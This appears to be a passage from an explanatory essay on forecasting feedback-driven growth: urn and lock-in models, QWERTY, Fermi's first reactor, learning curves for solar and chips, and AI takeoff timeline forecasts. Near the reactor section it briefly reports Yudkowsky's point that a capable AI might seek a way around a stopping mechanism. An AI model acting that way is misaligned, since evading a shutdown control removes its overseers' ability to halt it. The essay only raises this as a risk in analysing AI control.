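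Automated research could also slow the spread of discoveries. If AI agents find a method and keep the details in a company's private records, a departing employee may not understand it well enough to rebuild it. But a rival's agents might be able to rebuild it just from knowing that it works. Whether a small lead lasts depends heavily on which effect is larger.

### The urn example

Probability theory has a simple model of growth in which success attracts more success. An urn contains one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is blue, the urn then holds two blue balls and one red, so the chance of drawing blue next rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the second ball is also blue, the chance rises to 3/4.

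After three draws the urn holds five balls, of which one, two, three or four may be blue, each with probability 1/4. The possible outcomes remain equally likely however many draws are made, so at the start every final share is equally likely. Yet in any single run the share settles down, because each new ball changes it less as the urn fills. In *History Matters*, Hand suggests having each student in a class run the model separately. They will all see the share settle, but at different values.

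The table shows how well a forecaster could predict blue's final share in a run where blue gets ahead early. The typical error is one standard deviation.

| Balls in the urn | Blue balls | Forecast of blue's final share | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 29 points |
| 10 | 7 | 70% | 14 points |
| 100 | 70 | 70% | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 1 point |

At ten balls the forecaster still can't say much about the exact share, but blue already has a 91 per cent chance of finishing ahead. A head start has a similar effect. Hand simulated the competition between three nuclear reactor designs by starting with four balls for the light-water design, which the US Navy's research had favoured, and one for each of the others. Light water finished ahead in nine of ten simulations, with shares ranging from 28 to 81 per cent.

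The urn settles at a mixed share because the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to its share. If the chance is instead proportional to the square of the number of balls, two blue balls and one red give blue a chance of 4/5 instead of 2/3, and in the long run almost all the balls are one colour. With the square root, the shares drift back towards half and half. The threshold is a power of 1, as in the growth equation, but here it separates sharing from monopoly and doesn't determine speed.

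American inventors seem to have been near that line. From 1977 to 2009, the Santa Clara area produced 7.1 per cent of the patents in Murata and Nakajima's data and received 7.9 per cent of the top inventors who moved. The figures were 4.0 and 6.1 per cent for the San Francisco area, and 5.7 and 4.4 per cent for Los Angeles. This comparison is rough because it ignores people who left, but the pattern looks more like the ordinary urn than a process that ends with everyone in one city.

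### Arthur's competing technologies

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur developed a model from a 1983 working paper to explain how chance can decide a contest even when everyone chooses sensibly. In the model, two new technologies compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment.

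As an invented example, suppose half the buyers start out valuing technology A at 10 and B at 6, and the other half value A at 6 and B at 10. Each earlier buyer of a technology adds 1 to its value. At first people follow their own tastes, so the lead goes up and down like a count of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. Once A is five buyers ahead, everyone buys A from then on, because its lead adds 5 to its relative value and even the people who naturally prefer B only prefer it by 4.

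On average, one technology locks in after 25 buyers. A forecaster who knew all the preferences could predict that one technology would win, and roughly when, but would have only an even chance of naming the winner. If A gets three buyers ahead, its chance of winning rises to 80 per cent. If 60 per cent of buyers naturally preferred A, it would win 88 per cent of the time. If popularity instead lowered a technology's value, for example by making its materials scarce, the two would share the market in proportions the forecaster could predict from the start.

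Arthur applied similar reasoning to geography in *Silicon Valley Locational Clusters* (1989). If the benefit of having neighbours grows without limit, the whole industry ends up in one region, determined by natural attractions and the order in which companies arrive. If the benefit has a limit, some orders of arrival still concentrate the industry in one region, but others leave several regions sharing it as though clustering had no benefit.

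A limit seems more plausible for AI companies, since the largest ones keep losing people to rivals with more room to grow. If so, the talent loop by itself gives little reason to expect one laboratory to end up with all the best researchers. The loop could still add to advantages from data and computing power.

### The QWERTY dispute

The typewriter keyboard is the usual real-world example of lock-in. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) argues that the QWERTY layout won through an early accident. At the start of the 1880s, no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines existed in the United States, and rival designs were multiplying. People then developed touch typing, first on QWERTY machines. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, which gave offices more reason to buy machines with that layout. Changing the keys on a new machine was much cheaper than retraining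 a typist, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY too.

David thought the market had settled on the wrong keyboard layout. The main evidence was a US Navy experiment from the 1940s, in which typists who switched to a layout designed by August Dvorak supposedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's keyboard layout. In *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996), they explain the problem with a Navy experiment that compared the two. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak's layout became 75 per cent faster, and 18 who had extra training on QWERTY became 28 per cent faster. But the Navy's report compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, while it compared the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of their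 last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak, who held the patent on his layout, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and reportedly ran this one.

If there was no better keyboard to switch to, QWERTY's survival is poor evidence that markets get stuck with inferior products. This objection removes the most famous example of an inferior technology winning, but it doesn't refute Arthur's model, in which an inferior technology can win but doesn't have to.

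The early success of QWERTY may not have been an accident. On the first typewriters, neighbouring metal arms jammed if a typist struck them in quick succession. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, counted how often consecutive letters in *A Tale of Two Cities* would use neighbouring arms on an 1896 Remington. This would happen about once every 860 words with QWERTY, once every 27 with Dvorak's layout and once every 14 with an alphabetical one.

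Someone comparing keyboards in the 1870s could therefore have had good reason to bet on QWERTY just because it jammed less. By 1900, newer typewriters no longer needed a special layout to avoid jams, and the number of typists who already knew QWERTY was a better predictor of its success.

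## The first nuclear reactor: a takeoff predicted from its measured gain

On 2 December 1942, in a squash court under the stands of a University of Chicago stadium, the physicist Enrico Fermi correctly predicted when a nuclear chain reaction would begin to sustain itself. He could do this because his team had measured the feedback while it was still too weak to sustain the reaction. Chance also matters much less in a chain reaction than in a competition between two technologies, where a few early buyers can decide the winner and make it hard to forecast. A chain reaction involves so many neutrons that random differences in what individual neutrons do average out.

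The reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a stack of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium spaced through it. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The graphite slows the neutrons, making them more likely to split another atom.

### The reproduction factor

The strength of this feedback is the reproduction factor, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the atomic bomb project, explains it with 100 neutrons. The reaction grows if they produce 105 new ones, a factor of 1.05, and dies out if they produce 99. Some neutrons always escape through the sides, and others are absorbed by graphite, impurities and uranium atoms that don't split.

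Purer materials absorb fewer neutrons, and a larger pile lets a smaller share escape. In autumn 1941 Fermi reported a reproduction factor of about 0.87, calculated for a pile so large that no neutrons would escape. Physicists understood the theory almost completely by then, but none could be certain that the factor would ever exceed 1. Purer uranium oxide raised it to about 0.98 by May 1942 and to 1.007 in July. That month Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago project, predicted that it could reach 1.04 to 1.05 if the project also pumped the air out of the pile. The best oxide in the finished pile measured 1.039 with the air still in.

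All these figures came from piles too small to sustain a reaction. The physicists put a neutron source at the bottom of each one, measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out with height, and calculated what an infinitely large pile would do. They built thirty small piles before the full-size one.

### Counting neutrons below the threshold

Uranium atoms occasionally split without being hit, so the growing pile always contained some neutrons. If the reproduction factor is 0.9, each of these leads on average to 0.9 neutrons in the next generation, 0.81 in the one after, and so on. The total, including the original, is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. At 0.99 the total is 100, and at 0.999 it is 1,000. As the factor approaches 1, the neutron count grows without limit and its inverse falls to zero. It is much easier to extrapolate where the inverse will reach zero than to judge where a rising curve will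 become infinite.

*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the team did this. Each night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive it had become. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the foil's count, to allow for the higher count that a larger pile would give anyway. The table shows some of the results. The last column, a simple check that Fermi did not publish, shows where a straight line through each result and the one above it would reach zero.

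| Layers built | Foil count per minute | Radius squared / count | Straight-line forecast of the critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53.0 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.3 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

Fermi's curve reached zero at about layer 56. The straight-line forecasts rose toward that figure, so they erred on the safe side by predicting criticality too early. With less than half the pile built, the forecast from even this crude method was only about eight layers too low.

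The foil count rose almost 300-fold between layers 15 and 54, although the reaction still could not sustain itself. Someone watching only the count could easily have concluded that the reaction had already run away.

The plans had allowed for about 75 layers, mostly out of caution. Fermi later found that measurements on the small piles had understated the reproduction factor by only 0.003 or 0.004. By his formula, those measurements implied a critical radius of 367 centimetres, and the actual radius was about 355, so the forecast made before construction was only about 3 per cent too high.

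### Withdrawing the control rod

The team added one layer beyond the critical size, for a total of 57. Strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept the reproduction factor below 1. With all the cadmium removed, the factor was about 1.0006.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) describes how the physicist George Weil, on Fermi's orders, pulled the last control rod out in steps, usually of six inches or a foot. After each step the neutron count rose, then leveled off where Fermi had predicted. In mid-afternoon Fermi asked for another foot and told Compton that this time the count would keep climbing.

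Fermi knew how much each movement of the rod changed the reproduction factor, so he could use the earlier steps to predict when the count would stop leveling off. A forecaster who only extrapolated the pattern of those steps would have expected it to level off again. Fermi checked his prediction by calculating the rate of rise every few minutes with a slide rule. The percentage growth would have fallen if the count was going to level off, but it stayed constant, so the reaction was sustaining itself. The pile ran for 28 minutes and reached about half a watt.

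Fermi reports that the intensity doubled about every minute with all the cadmium removed. Later accounts often give two minutes, perhaps because Fermi also gives a "relaxation time" of about two minutes, a term that normally means the time to grow 2.7-fold. Over 28 minutes, the intensity would grow about 16,000-fold if it doubled every two minutes and about 270-million-fold if it doubled every minute.

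### Delayed neutrons

The pile grew slowly because a small share of neutrons appear late. Most are released the instant an atom splits, but some come from the fragments, seconds or even a minute later. In a May 1942 experiment described in the Smyth Report, physicists bombarded uranium oxide with neutrons, switched off the source and counted the neutrons that kept coming. They found that 1 per cent of the neutrons from fission were delayed, give or take 0.2 percentage points.

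*Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, from a US Department of Energy handbook, works through a typical reactor. Prompt neutrons take 0.00005 seconds to produce the next generation and delayed ones take 12.5 seconds. If 0.65 per cent are delayed, the average generation time is

0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5 = 0.0813 seconds

At a reproduction factor of 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations, because 1.0006^1,155 is about 2. The table shows how long that takes with and without the delay. The last column shows how much the reaction would grow in two seconds, the time the Chicago pile's safety rods needed to drop in.

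| Neutrons | Generation time | Doubling time | Growth in two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 per cent delayed | 0.0813 seconds | 94 seconds | 1.5 per cent |
| None delayed | 0.00005 seconds | 0.06 seconds | More than 20 billion-fold |

The handbook's figure of 94 seconds is fairly close to Fermi's minute, though it describes a different reactor from the Chicago pile. A gain that exceeds 1 by the same amount can therefore leave operators plenty of time or none.

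Delayed neutrons control how fast the reaction grows only while it can't sustain itself without them. At a reproduction factor of 1.0006, the prompt neutrons alone have a factor of 0.994, so the reaction would die out without the delayed ones. Once the total factor passes about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves. Raising the factor from 1.0006 to 1.01, an increase of less than 1 per cent, would make growth some 9,000 times faster, and the number of neutrons in the handbook's reactor would double in about a hundredth of a second.

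The team probably thought it had more room for error than it did, because the 1942 experiment had put the share of delayed neutrons at 1 per cent and the modern figure is 0.65 per cent. The error made no difference because the reactor's gain was 1.0006, and that excess of 0.06 per cent was well below both figures.

AI's fast software loop and slow chip loop can combine in the same way. Once the software loop's gain alone exceeds 1, progress no longer has to wait for chips, just as a reactor with a gain above 1.0065 no longer has to wait for delayed neutrons.

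### A constant rate and a rising rate

It is easy to confuse a reproduction factor above 1 with a loop gain above 1, but they lead to different kinds of growth. If N is the number of neutrons, then

dN/dt = c × N

where c is roughly the excess of the reproduction factor over 1, divided by the generation time. This is the earlier growth equation with r equal to 1. A larger excess makes c larger and growth faster, but r stays the same and so does each doubling time. If the first doubling takes a minute, the tenth takes a minute too. In a growth model with r at 1.5, the tenth doubling would take less than three seconds.

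The difference arises because people set the pile's reproduction factor by stacking bricks and moving rods, and the reaction then runs at that setting. In AI research, the models the loop produces can make its next round more productive.

A reproduction factor below 1 also has a different effect from a loop gain below 1. At a reproduction factor of 0.6, the chain reaction in a pile quickly dies out unless something keeps supplying neutrons, but a technology with a loop gain of 0.6 can keep improving indefinitely, though each doubling takes longer than the last.

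In AI development, the closest match to a reproduction factor is the effect of an extra boost. In the earlier example, a 1 per cent boost to AI labour grew to 2.5 per cent at a loop gain of 0.6, following the same formula as the neutrons, 1 / (1 − 0.6). With a gain above 1, the extra progress keeps growing relative to the trend, so the growth rate rises.

### Yudkowsky's analogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used the pile to explain what was missing from Good's argument about machines that design better machines. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asks how much further improvement an AI would get from reinvesting each improvement in itself, and describes three cases.

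If the factor is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which each further gain requires exponentially more effort and the AI soon runs out of improvements worth making. If the factor is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, because any one system contributes only a little to a large economy. In the third case, which corresponds to a reactor that prompt neutrons can sustain alone, an AI improves greatly by rewriting its own software or acquiring more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

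Yudkowsky supports the third case with human evolution, which did not take exponentially longer to produce each large increase in intelligence. This is some evidence against steep diminishing returns, but evolution changes brains by a very different process from engineering, so we can't infer much from it about the size of the gain in AI research.

Yudkowsky uses the pile only to introduce the question, and in a footnote he rejects any argument that AI must behave like uranium. He doesn't expect forecasts as exact as Fermi's, but hopes to establish whether the factor could exceed 1 and whether it could do so by a wide margin. This is a sensible use of the analogy, but his middle case equates steady exponential growth with a factor slightly above 1, as in a pile, whereas in the growth models steady exponential growth means a loop gain of exactly 1. Readers who move between the two definitions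 can easily mistake ordinary exponential progress for evidence of a coming explosion.

### What AI development shares with the pile

Fermi had to predict one mechanism, whose basic theory was nearly complete a year before the test. AI development has several loops that feed one another, and economists still disagree about whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Results from small tests also carried over well to the full pile, because physicists knew how the share of escaping neutrons depended on size. By contrast, small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some of the most important algorithms show most of their value only in large models.

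The reproduction factor also stayed almost the same as the pile's intensity rose, so a measurement at the start of the run still held at the end. This was partly an assumption. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that an unknown effect at higher intensities could have raised the factor faster than anyone could react. Something similar happened in the Castle Bravo bomb test, where a form of lithium that the designers expected to be inert reacted, and the explosion was three times as large as planned. In AI, the gain is expected to change as models improve, so a value measured today may not hold for the next generation.

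The gain in AI research can be estimated before it reaches the threshold, as the pile's could, but far less precisely. Fermi could distinguish a gain of 1.0006 from a gain of 1, while the estimates based on surveys of Anthropic's staff ranged from 0.15 to 0.95.

Fermi's method would also be very slow. In principle, a company could give its researchers a one-off boost, measure all the progress that followed and work out the gain from the total. But that progress takes longer to arrive as the gain approaches 1. If each trip around the loop takes three months, 90 per cent of the total arrives within about 14 months at a gain of 0.6, but only after five and a half years at 0.9. By then, newer models would have changed the gain. The pile settled in about five minutes even at a reproduction factor of 0.9994.

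AI's feedback loops are slower and leave more time to react, since a training run takes months. But the Chicago team had a reliable way to stop. Any one of the cadmium control rods could halt the reaction, and three people stood above the pile ready to flood it with a cadmium solution if the rods failed. If an AI company stops its own research, its rivals can carry on. Yudkowsky adds that uranium bricks don't try to push the control rod back out, whereas a capable AI might look for a way around an obstacle.

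Stopping AI research would also achieve less than stopping the pile did. When the rod went back in, the neutrons died away and the pile returned to its earlier state. An AI company that stopped its research would still have the models and algorithms it had developed, and could start again from there.

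## Microchips and solar panels: steady improvement from feedback

The growth rate of Fermi's pile stayed constant because nobody moved the control rod. Solar panels had no such control, yet they got cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades. Manufacturers learn to make panels more cheaply as they make more of them, lower prices attract more buyers, and higher sales lead to more production. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that solar modules cost about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Microchips have a similar loop and improved even faster.

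### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright described how aircraft became cheaper to build as workers gained experience. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, Wright considered only better ways of manufacturing a fixed design, not new designs. Forecasters now apply the relationship, called Wright's law, to technologies of all kinds:

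C = C₀ × X^(−w)

C is the cost of one unit, X is cumulative production (the total number of units made so far), C₀ is the cost of the first unit and w is a constant. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates that w is 0.38 for solar modules. Since 2^(−0.38) is 0.77, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by 23 per cent. Forecasters call this percentage the learning rate. A module that costs $1 per watt would cost 77 cents after one doubling, 59 cents after two and 7 cents after ten.

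The strength of the whole loop also depends on how buyers respond. If a 1 per cent lower price raises yearly sales by e per cent, then

dX/dt = k × X^(w × e)

This is the growth equation from the first section, with r = w × e. With w at 0.38, solar production would need a demand elasticity (e) of 2.6 to grow exponentially from this feedback alone. If e were 1.5, r would be 0.57. Each doubling of cumulative production would then take about a third longer than the last, unless subsidies or new uses also raised demand.

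We can't tell from past growth which of these was the case. In the data that Lafond and colleagues used, the natural logarithm of solar production rose by about 0.32 a year, while that of price fell by 0.12. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an apparent demand elasticity of 2.6, exactly at the threshold. But this calculation gives a gain of 1 for any technology whose production grows exponentially, even if subsidies caused all the growth. The loop also makes w harder to estimate, because higher production makes panels cheaper and cheaper panels raise production.

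Moore's law leaves production out. Gordon Moore, later the head of the chip company Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. The general version has costs falling by a constant percentage a year:

C = C₀ × e^(−mt)

Wright's law and Moore's law fit equally well if cumulative production, X, grows exponentially at rate g. Replacing X in Wright's law with e^(gt) gives C = C₀ × e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = w × g. For solar modules, w × g is 0.1209 and the measured m is 0.1213. Cumulative production grows more smoothly than yearly production because one unusual year adds little to the total.

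The laws' predictions differ only if production growth changes. The table shows the price each law predicts in ten years for a module that now costs $1 per watt.

| Growth of cumulative production | Wright's law | Moore's law |
|---|---|---|
| 17% a year | 55 cents | 30 cents |
| 37% a year (the historical rate) | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| 89% a year | 9 cents | 30 cents |

A government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels needs to know which law is right. If Wright's law describes cause and effect, subsidies make panels cheaper by increasing production, but under Moore's law the panels would have become cheaper anyway. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between cost and production is well established but that causation is not.

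### Testing the laws on past data

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each year in the record, they fitted the laws to earlier data only, then compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law made the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast badly, because its extra flexibility let it fit random fluctuations.

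Another of the laws made cost depend on each year's production, as it would if only factory size mattered. Its short-term predictions were worse, which suggests that manufacturers also learn from experience. Errors still varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so the choice of law mattered far less than the choice of technology.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with 51 technologies. They gave Wright's law an advantage by supplying the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's law.

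Farmer and Lafond worked out how quickly such forecasts should become unreliable. They treated the logarithm of cost as a steady trend plus a random shock each year, with each shock permanently shifting the level. The expected squared error is then

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m (no longer the rate in Moore's law) is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from getting the trend slightly wrong, an error that grows with every year it is projected forward.

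For solar modules K is about 0.15. The table shows the factor by which the actual price would typically differ from the forecast.

| Years ahead | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

Farmer and Lafond checked the method with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but were larger overall because a year of unusually high or low costs tends to affect the next. Allowing for this raises the 2.3 in the last row to 3.2. That is still well below the sevenfold fall in price that solar's trend implies over 20 years, so the forecast is useful. Errors also shrank when the forecasts used more past data, as they should if each technology's rate of improvement is fairly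 stable.

Technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more. On average, K is about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, measured in logarithms. If this held for AI, algorithmic efficiency that triples in a typical year could easily rise anywhere from 1.3-fold to sevenfold in a given year, so one very good year would be weak evidence of a takeoff. This estimate extrapolates beyond the fastest technology in the data, DNA sequencing, whose cost fell about 2.3-fold a year, and nobody has a long enough series on AI algorithms to check it.

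### Why solar projections were too low

The best-known projections of solar power come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments. *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by Greenpeace's news outlet Unearthed, reports that the agency's outlooks from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add 1 to 5 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2015. The actual figure was 50. The energy analyst Jonathan Koomey describes the pattern behind these errors in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that annual installations would stay at about that level.

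The IEA can reply that its *World Energy Outlook* explores possible futures and "does not aim to forecast the future" (*World Energy Outlook 2018*). A scenario that assumes governments add no new policies will fall short if they do add them. But the agency's ambitious scenarios were too low as well. Three researchers at LUT University in Finland, writing in pv magazine, reviewed the outlooks from 1993 to 2022. In the most ambitious scenario they found, yearly installations peaked at 657 GW in 2040. By one count, the world installed 664 GW in 2025 (Casey, *World adds 664GW of solar PV in 2025*, 2026), although other counts are lower.

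Commercial forecasters, who had more reason to be accurate, also underestimated solar growth. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to level off at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. Installations had already reached about 135 GW by late 2021, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*.

Forecasters also underestimated how fast costs would fall. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 per cent a year and none reached 6 per cent, but costs fell by 15 per cent a year. Over the decade, costs fell by about 80 per cent, while the average projection implied a fall of 23 per cent.

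Many of the models behind these projections already included Wright's law. Cheaper solar power led to more installations, which made it cheaper still, so the modelled growth could be faster than modellers thought plausible. They therefore limited how fast companies could install panels and set minimum costs. Real prices repeatedly fell below these minimums. Way and colleagues think the limits are probably an important reason for the models' errors. The LUT researchers add that the IEA's scenarios made too little use of batteries and of fuels made with electricity, both of which let a power system absorb more solar.

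The modellers had good reason to include limits, since a feedback loop without any would eventually produce absurd numbers. But they were wrong to choose those limits without evidence of where the real ones were.

### Newer forecasts and flat prices

Way and colleagues left out the minimum costs and used Wright's law with error ranges tested on past data. Their forecasts depend on how much solar the world installs. In their fastest scenario, the 95 per cent range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

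The cost of solar electricity has stopped falling since they published. It fell by 90 per cent between 2010 and 2024, according to International Renewable Energy Agency figures reported in Energy-Storage.news' *IRENA*. But PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* gives $43 per megawatt-hour for 2024 and $44 for 2025. Dardour and Zamora (2026), in the agency's report on 2025, expect costs to fall until 2035, but more slowly than before.

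A rough calculation shows how far this departs from Wright's law. Cumulative capacity grew by about 28 per cent in 2025, so with w at 0.38 the cost should have fallen by about 9 per cent. It rose by 2 per cent. The difference is smaller than a typical yearly shock to module prices, so one such year doesn't count for much against the forecast. (The comparison is loose, because the cost of electricity also includes land, labour and interest.)

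Forecasts this cautious are seldom badly wrong, but they are slow to show that a trend has ended. If capacity kept growing by 28 per cent a year and the cost stayed flat for ten years, the forecast would still be off by less than twice the typical error.

### The research behind Moore's law

A steady trend can also take much more effort to maintain over time. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that the doubling of transistor density described by Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (The Register, 2017) puts the yearly decline in the industry's research productivity at about 6.8 per cent, which compounds to a factor of 18 in a little over 40 years.

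The density chart shows none of this, because companies kept hiring researchers. If they had kept the number at its early-1970s level, a doubling would now take about 36 years instead of two, assuming a team one-eighteenth the size takes 18 times as long. Someone extrapolating the chart would have been right for decades without knowing that the trend depended on a growing research budget.

An economist commenting in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After about 25 doublings, chips are some 32 million times as dense as they were, so the latest doubling adds vastly more transistors than the first did. The economist therefore finds it unsurprising that the latest doubling takes more people, and considers constant percentage growth an odd standard. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but it doesn't help predict whether percentage growth will continue, which still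 depends on whether companies can keep increasing the research effort.

Research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled roughly 20 times. This is why the earlier estimates of diminishing returns for hardware were so mild. The history of chips is therefore consistent with a slowdown but also, if AI supplies the growing research effort, with a speed-up.

Moore's law may also have helped to bring about the progress it predicted. *The real cost of sequencing* notes that chip companies used it to plan their research and development. A supplier that expects customers to want chips twice as dense in two years will try to have the equipment ready. The law's success is therefore weaker evidence that an outsider could have predicted progress in an industry without such a shared timetable.

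### Technologies that did not keep improving

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, corn, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity. This made sense because they were studying technologies that improve. But they tested each technology's whole record, so one that improved for ten years and then stalled was more likely to be dropped. Dropping such technologies would remove some of the worst forecasts from the results.

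The original collection was selective too. Much of it came from published studies of learning curves, and researchers have little reason to publish a curve for a product that never got cheaper. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias and suspect that it explains why early studies so often found learning rates near 20 per cent. According to Way and colleagues, the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation. The cost of carbon capture and storage has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use.

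Solar and nuclear power show how hard it is to pick a winning technology early. The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956, and solar cells had their first practical use on a satellite in 1958. The price of solar modules then fell more than 2,000-fold, while the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States rose two- or threefold. Neither technology had a cost record in the 1950s from which to forecast this. Even with more information, experts underestimated American nuclear costs by about a factor of three for several decades. Farmer and Lafond point out that a 1980 forecast based only on growth in nuclear production would also have been far too optimistic.

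The tests therefore support forecasts only for technologies that have already been getting cheaper for a decade or more. For these, the past rate of decline in cost is a good guide to the rate over the next decade. In AI, the closest comparison is the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, which has fallen for years. The comparison is much weaker for a capability that no system yet has.

### Breaks and ceilings

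*Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects 547 GW of new solar installations in 2026, down 14 per cent from 634 GW in 2025 and the first fall in more than a decade. In August the research firm BloombergNEF was still forecasting 649 GW. On 30 November it cut this to 556 GW, its third reduction of 2026 (Joule Post, *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters*, 2026). The August forecast was about 17 per cent higher than the November one, although the year was already more than half over.

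China accounted for about 73 per cent of the cut. Chinese solar farms used to receive fixed payments for their electricity, but under rules China introduced in 2025, they have to sell it on the open market for much less. BloombergNEF also thinks several large markets are reaching saturation. When many panels produce power at midday, the price drops and grid operators sometimes have to switch panels off. Adding capacity therefore makes the next panel less profitable, so the loop weakens even if panels keep getting cheaper.

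The learning curve contains no information about either cause. A forecaster could have learned of the Chinese rules in advance by following policy, and anticipated saturation from midday electricity prices.

Simple extrapolation of production has now overestimated solar growth, which official projections had underestimated. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5 per cent a year for 30 years and calculated that, at this rate, it would supply a fifth of the world's energy by 2027. They offered this only as a trend, without error ranges. The roughly 550 GW added in 2026 will increase total capacity by about 18 per cent. In the IEA's 2022 net-zero scenario, 15,500 GW supplies 18 per cent of primary energy. At that ratio, the roughly 3,500 GW in place by the end of 2026 would supply about 4 per cent.

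Growth in new technologies usually follows an S-curve, whose top is hard to estimate early on. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting them. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Moore's law as a series of overlapping S-curves, in which a new technique takes over as an old one levels off. Someone who correctly estimated the limit of one technique would therefore still have predicted the end of Moore's law too early.

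Acceleration can also go unnoticed. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, although an exponential curve fits shorter periods well. A forecaster with 20 years of data could easily mistake a slowly rising growth rate for a constant one.

The IEA now expects 632 GW of new solar in 2030 and BloombergNEF expects 658 GW, both close to the 2025 level. The IEA wrongly projected flat installations for years, but this time there is direct evidence of saturation. However, batteries can store midday power for the evening, and the installed cost of large batteries fell by nearly 30 per cent in 2025, according to Dardour and Zamora. If batteries keep getting cheaper at roughly that rate, the market will be able to absorb more solar before it saturates.

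## Forecasts of an AI takeoff and why their dates move

There has never been an AI takeoff, so forecasters can't check their methods against past ones, the way forecasters of solar prices could use decades of yearly data. Instead, they extrapolate something they can already measure, such as the length of the tasks models can complete, and then guess what level a takeoff would require. The AI Futures Project, which predicts the automation of coding partly from revenue, publishes its reasoning along with its dates. Between April 2025 and November 2026, it moved those dates several years later and then several years earlier.

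### The 2027 scenario and its correction

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and others, 2025) is a detailed story about how AI might develop, in which AI takes over a leading company's programming early in 2027, speeds up its research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The model behind the story extrapolated METR's measurements of task length. With middle settings, it put the arrival of a "superhuman coder" in January 2027 if task lengths grew faster than exponentially, and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the model might be wrong and gave a superhuman coder an even chance of arriving by 2030.

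In December 2025 the group replaced the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts the same coder for December 2031, about five years after the earlier of the two previous dates, and breaks down the difference.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI-assisted research | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Experimental compute counted as an input | About 1 year |
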